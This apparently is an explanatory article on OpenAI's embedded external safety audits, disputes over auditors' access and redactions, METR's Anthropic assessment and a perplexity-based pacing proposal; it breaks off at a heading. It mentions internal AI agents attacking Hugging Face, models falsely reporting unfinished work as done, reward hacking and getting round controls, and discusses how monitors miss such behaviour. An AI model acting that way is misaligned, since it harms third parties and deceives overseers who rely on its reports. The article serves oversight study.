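The scope of Apollo's work is crucial because one bad set of tasks can refute the claim, but supporting it takes broad evidence. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said in early December that OpenAI had taken the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI disputes this, and talks continue. If access were that narrow, Apollo might still find a bad incentive, but it could not vouch for the rest of that model's training or for any other model, and it could say almost nothing about internal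 use.

### METR and the largest reinforcement learning run

METR will look for misaligned behaviour of any kind in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. The largest run is a sensible choice because it gives a model the most opportunity to learn unintended ways of raising its score.

OpenAI says METR will be able to sample checkpoints, monitoring records and rollouts, which are complete records of a model's attempts at a task. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed limits. It can search the records, analyse what it finds and run elicitation experiments, in which researchers try to bring out behaviour that a model may not show by default. An assessor who finds strange behaviour in the records can then test whether a checkpoint will repeat it.

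This freedom matters because random sampling alone is a weak way to find rare behaviour. If METR read 3,000 randomly chosen attempts and found nothing wrong, it could be about 95% confident that misbehaviour occurred in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. In a hypothetical run of 10 million attempts, that would still allow for almost 10,000 bad ones, and a few of those could be as serious as the July attack. METR can find more by searching where misbehaviour is most likely, such as in tasks where cheating would be easy, but it would then be harder to estimate how common misbehaviour is across the whole run.

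The most informative bad result would be serious misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors had not flagged, since it would reveal a problem with the monitoring as well as the model. METR could also estimate how much misbehaviour the monitors miss. If METR found 40 bad attempts and the monitors had flagged 30 of them, the monitors would have missed a quarter. The true share missed could be higher, because METR might overlook the same kinds of behaviour as the monitors.

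If METR found many problems but OpenAI had already caught nearly all of them, the result would be mixed, because the training would be producing misbehaviour but the company would at least know about it. The best outcome for OpenAI would be if METR found very little misbehaviour of any kind. That result would apply to only one run, and it would not show how the resulting model behaves once staff give it real work and wider permissions, or what the next and probably larger run will produce.

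The size of METR's team and the length of its assessment do not appear to be public. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, which will test OpenAI's monitoring systems again after the exercise METR described in October.

### Transluce and the quality of OpenAI's own tests

Apollo and METR will study models directly. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will instead assess how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Some of its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

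Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses in post-training to check whether a model deceives people, manipulates them or engages in reward hacking. It will see a selection of these tests, many of them unpublished, and can try a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw chains of thought and run some of its own tests. It will also have many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases.

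These training transcripts may be the most useful part. Suppose a model does well on OpenAI's honesty test, which checks whether it lies when answering factual questions, but in the transcripts it often tells users it has finished a job when it has not. The test score would be accurate, but the test would miss the kind of dishonesty most likely to cause trouble in an agent. Transluce can find such gaps by comparing scores with behaviour elsewhere.

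OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes three approaches and their limits: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which people try to expose bad behaviour. The problems with fixed tests include evaluation awareness and results that may not carry over to realistic situations. Transluce can help establish how serious those problems are in practice.

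A good report from Transluce would mean that people could put more trust in the test scores. Those scores could still be bad, so the report would not show that OpenAI's models are aligned. A bad report would weaken every safety case that relies on the tests, since OpenAI would have been treating a pass as stronger evidence than it was, though it would not prove that the models are misaligned.

Transluce has just six weeks to judge a whole testing programme, and it will see only some of the tests. It also cannot publish results about internal-only models, so outsiders may learn whether the tests work on released products but not on experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face.

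### Goodfire and what happens inside the models

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means studying the calculations inside a neural network to work out how it produces its answers. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment.

This could help where a model's written reasoning is unreliable, a weakness in the other three assignments. For instance, Goodfire could collect cases in which a model is known to have deceived someone and look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies the deception. If the same pattern appeared during an ordinary task where the model's written reasoning looked innocent, OpenAI's researchers would know where to investigate. They might also see the pattern becoming more common during training and fix the cause before the run finished.

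Such a pattern would be a lead but not proof of deception, since the same internal activity might also appear when, for example, a model reads a story about a liar. Failing to find the pattern would prove even less, because a method that works on known examples of deception can miss a new kind. Goodfire's results will be most convincing where they agree with other evidence, such as a transcript in which the model says one thing and does another.

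Goodfire's work also has a different audience from the others'. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work progresses. OpenAI has not given it a specific safety claim to confirm or reject, and neither a team size nor an end date appears to be public. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

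His description seems fair. If Goodfire finds a fault in a training run and OpenAI corrects it, the model may be safer, and that may be worth more than another published report. But the public will find it hard to tell whether the work succeeded. Apollo could conclude that a particular claim about OpenAI's models is false, but Goodfire's work does not lead to that kind of finding.

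## The dispute over access and independence

Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the agreements OpenAI reached in November give them less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Two days after OpenAI announced the programme, NPR reported that many AI safety researchers thought it fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but is glad the programme exists, since OpenAI picked credible partners and gave them valuable questions to investigate.

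A researcher employed at a lab can usually search internal documents, follow colleagues' discussions and ask whoever seems likely to know the answer. An assessor who needs permission for each of these steps is mostly limited to investigating what they already suspect, and the company learns of those suspicions from the requests.

The terms differ between assessors. The table compares what Transluce has published about its agreement with Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz and NPR describe them.

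| Term | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time inside OpenAI | Four months | Six weeks |
| Talking to staff | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it | The published terms cover models, tests, transcripts and documents, but do not mention interviews |
| What OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
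| Further limit on publishing | Nothing based on talks with staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about internal-only models |
| Planned public reports | Two | One |

### Systems, documents and Slack

In its announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The resources it lists include source code, monitoring systems, technical documentation, checkpoints and data, and each assessor gets what its evaluation needs. According to NPR, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad defended the arrangement on X as "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

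Ahmad and the critics can both be right, because assessors can have deep access within a narrow scope. Few outsiders have ever read the raw chain of thought of an unreleased model. But a narrow scope determines in advance where the assessors will look, and the July attack began somewhere OpenAI itself was not looking carefully enough.

Suppose an assessor studying a training run notices that two days of monitoring records are missing. An employee could look up the engineers' notes on the outage, but the assessor would have to ask OpenAI, which would decide whether to share them. OpenAI might well agree, but having to make dozens of such requests would slow an investigation that has only six weeks.

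Transluce can ask for more access during its work. It will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because OpenAI would have to consider how each refusal will look to the public, but it does not help with records that Transluce never learns about.

OpenAI has come closer to keeping the physical part of Altman's promise, which included desks and laptops. It will provide Transluce with devices and a temporary workspace on site, but it falls short on what the assessors can access there.

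Assessors cannot open Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR. Staff messages would be especially useful for determining whether OpenAI ignored or missed the warning signs in the July attack, which remains unclear. A log can show when a monitor raised an alarm, but an assessor would want the conversation that followed to find out whether anyone read the alarm and why they decided to carry on.

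OpenAI has good reasons to keep outsiders off Slack in general. A company's messages include personal matters, business plans and legal advice, and OpenAI now has a lawsuit to defend. But it could give assessors access to only the channels where teams run training and respond to alarms. That would give them much of what they need without exposing the rest.

### Conversations with staff

In its announcement, OpenAI offered discussions with researchers and engineers, but Von Arx said only two of the four organisations "seem to really be allowed to talk to employees". Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the approved list.

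Apollo's rule about employees who approach it may matter more than the list. If an engineer whom OpenAI has not approved is worried about a training run, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI would then know who had come forward, which may especially deter the people with the most to report.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, which could make staff even warier of talking to assessors. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because colleagues may not know what those grounds were. A confidential channel to the assessors would reduce this problem, but Apollo's rule prevents one for anyone outside the approved group.

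Apollo also cannot publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI officially confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it by other means. Checking is sensible because an engineer may misremember an event or be guessing about another team's work, and a report that repeated the mistake would be unfair to OpenAI and mislead readers.

Financial auditors also ask a company's managers to confirm important statements in writing, but they treat the confirmation as one piece of evidence among others. OpenAI's attestation matters more, since it can determine whether Apollo may publish the information.

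Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down training. If the system's records show the gap, Apollo can publish the finding without OpenAI's help. If no accessible record exists, Apollo needs the attestation. OpenAI can decline to give it, in which case Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not whether the engineer was wrong or the company was embarrassed.

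### Redactions and unreleased models

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo says in the thread that Mowshowitz quotes that OpenAI may not request redactions "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them.

This protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. Suppose Apollo found 2,000 training tasks in which attempts that got round a control scored twice as well as the others. OpenAI could not remove the finding because it looks bad, but it could ask Apollo to remove the description of the tasks, their number and the scores if all of these were confidential. Apollo might then report only that some training tasks rewarded subversion. Readers could not tell how serious the flaw was and would have to trust Apollo's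 judgement.

The rule about unfavourable findings is also hard to enforce, because almost all detailed evidence about an unreleased model is confidential. If Apollo could show the full evidence to someone outside OpenAI who could judge whether a redaction was necessary, it would not have to guess at the company's motive.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and can request redactions. Transluce is allowed to say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce's published terms do not include Apollo's explicit rule against redacting a finding because it is unfavourable.

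Security is a weaker reason for secrecy in Transluce's assessment than it would be in a test of hacking skills. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is a clearly defined, reproducible fault that attackers could soon use to cause real harm and that the developer can feasibly fix. Transluce warns the developer about such faults before it tells the public. Most of what it studies counts as behavioural flaws, which would generally include deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Publishing the fact that a model overstates its success would do little to help criminals. OpenAI's stronger argument for redactions in this assessment is that the details of its tests are valuable to competitors.

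The ban on results about internal-only models goes further, because it applies even to results that contain nothing sensitive. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's honesty test worked well on a released model but failed badly on an experimental one. Its public report could describe only the success. Unless Transluce clearly explained the omission, readers might trust the test more than Transluce did.

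Transluce will give its complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety, so OpenAI's managers cannot hide bad news about an experimental model from the people who are supposed to supervise them. This arrangement does not inform the public, and its value depends on what the committee does with the report.

The lawsuit could give these private reports more weight. The Foundation is one of the two defendants, and the state could ask the court to order it to hand over relevant documents. If the committee had read a clear warning and OpenAI proceeded anyway, the company would find it harder to argue that it did not know about the danger. But that possibility also gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to prefer narrow assessments, so the lawsuit could make safety better or worse.

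### Vetting, pay and appeals

Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Most of this is unobjectionable, since any company would want to check who is handling its unreleased models. Conflicts of interest leave more room for judgement. OpenAI could reasonably exclude someone who works for a competitor, but if it treated past criticism as a conflict, it would be choosing its own examiners. That risk is greater with former employees, who know where to look for problems and may also have a grievance.

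OpenAI also has protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off periods", which organisations generally use to stop people from moving straight from assessing a company to working for it. This is sensible in a small field where OpenAI is a likely future employer for many assessors. Someone who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody is paying them for the assessment.

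Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI provides the equipment and covers the cost of computing, which could be large. The lack of payment removes the most obvious financial pressure, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. It hopes to return in 2027 with broader access, and OpenAI could refuse.

Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, believing it could be more valuable on its own. Goodfire is evidently willing to say no to OpenAI, but it is not well placed to act as an independent check, because OpenAI wanted to own it and OpenAI's researchers are its main readers. This matters less for Goodfire, whose assignment is to help fix models, than it would for Apollo.

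If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it starts with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also take concerns directly to the committee. The procedure is clear, and the committee is at least separate from the managers who run the experiments, but everyone who can rule on an appeal belongs to OpenAI or to the nonprofit above it.

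### OpenAI's reply and the standards that exist

OpenAI answered the criticism by telling NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns so that the industry can develop best practices.

OpenAI did not need an industry standard to know what Altman had promised, because "employee level" access means the access that OpenAI's employees have. The industry does lack a settled standard for this kind of work. Labs had only just begun to admit embedded evaluators, and a pilot is a reasonable way to find out which rules are workable.

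OpenAI also had detailed proposals to work from. GovAI published its paper, by Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors, on 21 September, eight weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The paper examines seven design questions: scope, how assessors gather information, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It describes embedded assessments as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documentation. OpenAI's terms give much less access than that to staff, and somewhat less to systems and documentation.

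They also argue that embedding can make deep access safer because it allows stronger security controls. An assessor who reads sensitive records on a company's own machine, in its own office, does not have to take copies away. Since OpenAI already requires assessors to work on site, this weakens the security argument for withholding so much material from them. However, an assessor could still remember a secret and reveal it later.

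The paper recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots are temporary, so Apollo's two reports over four months would meet the quarterly recommendation only while the pilot lasts, and only if they came out on time. Continuity matters because labs keep training new models, and a favourable report in March would be of limited use for a model that began training in April. OpenAI does better on the recommendation for clear escalation, at least in Transluce's agreement.

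The AI Evaluator Forum established AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, as a general standard for outside evaluations. Requirement 5.4 is that evaluators publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce designed its own policy to be consistent with that requirement.

Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI. This should make its report easier to compare with other evaluations, and readers will not have to rely on OpenAI's description of the access as deep. But AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent work of any kind, so an evaluation could meet them without giving anyone the access of an employee. Transluce has also promised only to report how its conditions compare with the standard, not that they will meet it.

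OpenAI says access will deepen, and the follow-up assessments planned with Transluce and METR are some evidence of that. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI appears to be backing away from Altman's pledge, but hopes the pilot will be a step towards keeping it. To show that access has deepened, the next agreements would need to include what the first ones left out, such as Slack and freer conversations with staff, and not just allow a longer assessment under the same restrictions.

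### Apollo's complaint in December

Within three weeks, one of the assessors was publicly arguing with OpenAI. Apollo Research had already written on 29 September that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access". A day later, it warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

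Apollo Research announced a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. It accepted OpenAI's terms even though, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it had said before the December dispute that they did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". That right lets an assessor accept imperfect access without pretending that it is adequate.

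Meinke then complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to Faisal. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the company's decision while talks continued.

The word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had said that Apollo would work in two stages, so it may have meant to start with one part of one training run and widen the access later. But it had announced much broader access than that for the first stage alone. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced, even if it intended to offer more later. Chen could settle this by publishing the list of what OpenAI had proposed to open.

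Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. This general defence of its record does not address how much Apollo can see.

Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, the group wrote that Apollo got less access than OpenAI had announced, which was already less than Altman had promised, and that this access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo and von Arx's earlier comments to NPR should not count as two independent opinions. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. Having worked there, they know better than most outsiders which records exist and how much an assessor would miss without them.

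Nightingale has a good case on the memo's narrower point, because access to one part of one model's training would leave most of Apollo's assigned questions unanswered.

The dispute is also some evidence of Apollo's independence. Apollo depends on OpenAI for access, which gave it a reason to keep quiet, but it complained publicly while that access was still under negotiation. The complaint might get Apollo better terms, but it might also lead OpenAI to choose a less troublesome assessor next time, and none of the published terms would prevent that.

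OpenAI has a political reason to reach an agreement. It has resisted publicly led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, as Faisal notes. It has also argued that labs can keep the industry safe by hosting groups like Apollo. That argument is much harder to make if Apollo says it cannot evaluate the models properly.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

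Anthropic made the original pledge of employee-like access, and its evaluators are supposed to have permanent access to the company. This arrangement is closer than OpenAI's pilots to the continuous assessment GovAI recommends. METR's work at Anthropic also shows what can happen when an outside group reaches an important conclusion and the company controls the evidence.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research, which makes it evidence of an early form of recursive self-improvement. NPR reported that the findings raised concern about how close the leading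 companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear test of success. Models could be improving more slowly at work that requires judgement about what to do. Even so, an outside group had found something important that the public could not have learned by testing Anthropic's released models. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this criticism, which counts in favour of the arrangement.

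Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. If the evidence described how Anthropic uses AI to do research faster, releasing it could worsen the problem METR was reporting. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to withhold the evidence, because releasing it would help competitors.

Apollo's terms would allow a similar outcome at OpenAI, where an unfavourable conclusion could be published without much of the evidence for it. Readers of METR's report cannot check the estimate themselves, so they have to rely on METR's competence and honesty. Someone who suspects that the true increase is 50% or 200% has little evidence with which to challenge the estimate. Anthropic could reduce this problem without helping its competitors by showing the unredacted evidence to a second independent group and letting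 that group say whether it agrees with METR.

Before the September pledges, companies already controlled what assessors could disclose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Embedding can let assessors see more than METR did, but the public may not see much more as long as companies control disclosure.

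Anthropic also kept the final say over how it described its own position. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR had estimated that AI was already responsible for most of a twofold acceleration.

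## The chief scientist's proposal for shared limits

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but outsiders had no good way to compare that pace with another lab's. On 22 November, six days after California sued OpenAI, the company's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that labs should compare their models by perplexity. Every lab could use this measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores as a first step.

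Pachocki wants labs to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stop when their models reach the first one. They could go further only once people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which he described in September as less and less reliable. Once the milestone was reached, the labs would move on to the next limit, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) from the German site KIberblick. They would also agree on common ways to test models and check each other's safety claims, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

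Pachocki's proposal is more definite than his September essay because it names something to measure. Unlike a fixed-length pause, which ends on a set date even if researchers have learned nothing, the stop would last until the safety work is finished. A lab that wants to resume therefore has a commercial reason to finish that work. It also has a reason to declare the work finished too early, so it matters who decides when it is done.

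The limits would apply while a lab is still training a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal research models, so a rule about releases would not have covered them.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. At every step it gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

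perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. The average inside the brackets is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. OpenAI published this number.

Suppose the test text includes the line of code "for i in range(10)". After "for", a model gives "i" a probability of 0.5. It then gives "in" 0.9 and "range" 0.8, but "10" only 0.1, because the preceding text doesn't show how many times the loop should run. (This example leaves out the brackets.) The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30. They average 0.83, and the exponential of 0.83 is about 2.3. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability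 of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

One hard token accounts for more than two thirds of the total in this example. If a better model had worked out from the rest of the program that 10 was fairly likely, and given it a probability of 0.2, the log-perplexity would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.66. Most code is easy to predict, so good models differ mainly on the hard parts, and a small change in the average can reflect a large improvement there. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković et al., 2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better score only if it is also correspondingly more accurate.

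Pachocki thinks this measure captures something basic about AI. He thinks the many techniques labs apply after pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on a huge amount of data. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a file can use short codes for the tokens the predictor rates as likely and longer codes for the rest.

### OpenAI's published scores

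The scores cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). OpenAI tested the base models (after pretraining but before post-training) on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The table shows the scores that KIberblick lists, the abilities Pachocki associates with each, and the perplexity under two possible readings of the logarithm.

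| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity if natural log | Perplexity if base 2 | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.88 | Useful chains of thought, which led to reasoning models |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Below 1.74 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.69 | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
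| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 1.60 to 1.62 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to change the field |

The natural-log column is very probably correct. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the chart using natural logarithms, and machine-learning software normally uses them to calculate cross-entropy loss. By that column's figures, a million tokens of OpenAI's code would compress to about 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5 and 137 kilobytes with the newer model, if both models divided the text into the same tokens.

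The test uses OpenAI's private code, which models are less likely to have seen in training because it is not on the public internet. But nobody outside the company can repeat the test, and the scores measure only how well the models predict one company's code, rather than text in general. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

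The scores barely improved for years and then began improving quickly. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

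If the faster pace continued, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six. By spring 2027, it could reach the range where Pachocki expects unknown new abilities. At the earlier pace, this would take about three years.

It is unclear how reliable the recent trend is. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the steep fall is partly due to a backlog of research and may slow once the backlog clears. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing than this one.

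Part of the pattern might also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the whole text as well as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91, because the same total uncertainty would be spread over fewer tokens. This could have hidden real progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the sharp fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

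### Why Pachocki prefers perplexity to benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, so it stops being informative once models can do nearly all of them. Pachocki argues that this now happens quickly, while perplexity has stayed the same measure for years and has reliably signalled new abilities. OpenAI has used perplexity internally since at least 2019, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's interview with MIT Technology Review. The formula is standard and any lab can use it, although Newsroom America calls the measure proprietary because only OpenAI's test text is private.

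In the interview, Pachocki also objected that benchmarks are open to interpretation and that labs can game them. A lab has to choose how to word the questions, how long a model may think and how many attempts it gets, and each choice can change the result. Labs can also train on tasks that resemble the test. A base model's perplexity on a fixed text leaves less room for such choices, although a lab that knew the text could still train on it.

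Pachocki's best argument is that a limit on a general measure could let labs stop before a model gained an ability that nobody had thought to test for. A hacking benchmark measures only hacking. Pachocki does not know what models will be able to do at 0.68 or 0.70, and he thinks it possible that no one is testing for it today. Labs would also get an early warning, because they can measure perplexity before post-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that the measure is useful for forecasting a model's strength but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits.

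But the link between scores and abilities is much easier to see in hindsight. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki has matched a few scores from one company to the abilities its models turned out to have. This makes it plausible that another large fall in the score will bring something important, but it gives little reason to set a limit at 0.70 rather than 0.72.

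Labs could instead limit the computing power they use in training. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. If a lab found a way to train the same model with half the computing power, a cap on computing power would let it build a much stronger model than intended, while a perplexity limit would still stop it at the same score. That advantage applies only to pretraining, and Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning can make a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

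### Why Pachocki expects faster pretraining from 2027

Pachocki's urgency comes partly from what he saw in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model that scored about 0.76, solutions to problems that had been open for years began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research, possibly as early as 2027.

Yang (2026) reports in the Chinese article *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* that models have already begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. A better algorithm gets a lower perplexity from the same computing power. The resulting model may then be better at proposing the next algorithm, which would speed up progress further. Pachocki does not think this requires full recursive self-improvement with no people involved. Human researchers could still choose and run the experiments, while models supplied many more good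 ideas than the researchers would have had alone. In the MIT Technology Review interview, he said breakthroughs could come within months, particularly in pretraining.

Pretraining research suits AI in one respect, because it has a clear target. An idea either lowers the score or it doesn't.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker here because pretraining ideas are harder to check. A computer can often check a proof soon after a model writes it. A pretraining idea needs experiments, and one that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Running the large experiment takes weeks or months and a lot of expensive hardware, however capable the model that proposed the idea. AI could therefore produce many promising ideas in 2027 without speeding up pretraining as much.

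OpenAI's scores do not settle how likely Pachocki's scenario is. If gw is right, people did most of the research behind the 2026 improvement, so the improvement is not evidence that AI had begun to speed up pretraining. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against the computing power used to train each model rather than against the date. That would help separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs, and only gains from better algorithms would support the idea that AI research is speeding itself up.

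Pachocki is less hopeful about safety research. According to Yang, he thinks alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up with a burst of progress in pretraining. He also expects models to become more aware of how people test and train them, which would make existing audits less reliable. This is his main reason for wanting labs to be ready to stop. If models could improve greatly within months but monitoring methods took years to develop, more safety research alone would not close the gap.

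### Why one lab stopping alone would not be enough

Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that an AI arms race was his biggest concern. He said labs want to slow down, but any company that slowed down alone would risk handing control of the technology's future to whoever did not. He wants companies at home and abroad to cooperate.

A stop by one lab alone would also delay progress only briefly. Suppose all labs used the same test text, and the leader stopped at 0.76 while its two closest rivals were at 0.77 and 0.80. If the rivals improved at OpenAI's pace since February, the first would catch up in under a month and the second in about three months. After that, companies that had chosen not to stop would have the most capable models.

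Whether an agreement would solve this depends on what the labs want. If each lab would rather stop together than race, but would rather race than stop alone, they mainly need assurance about each other, and publishing scores helps by letting each see where the others are. If each would most like to keep going while its rivals stop, every lab has a reason to cheat, and an agreement needs enforcement. Pachocki's remark that labs want to slow down suggests he thinks the first case is closer to the truth. That view has not been seriously tested, because no lab has yet had to give up a lead.

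OpenAI's leaders have also argued that a company should act alone if it must. Stanciuc notes that Sam Altman said at Dreamforce, a Salesforce conference, that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. In September Pachocki promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, but added that "broader interventions are required". These positions are compatible because a lab that stops can prevent its own models from causing an accident, but not a rival's. OpenAI paused some or all of its most advanced training twice in the months before the lawsuit, each time for two weeks or less. Such short pauses hurt a company much less than waiting for a new way to monitor models, which could take years.

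Pachocki wrote that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this drawback. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published" in a while, hoped that the field could agree on common limits, and connected the essay to the White House accord. His support matters because he can commit OpenAI to a limit, which Pachocki's essay alone does not do.

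### What the proposal leaves open

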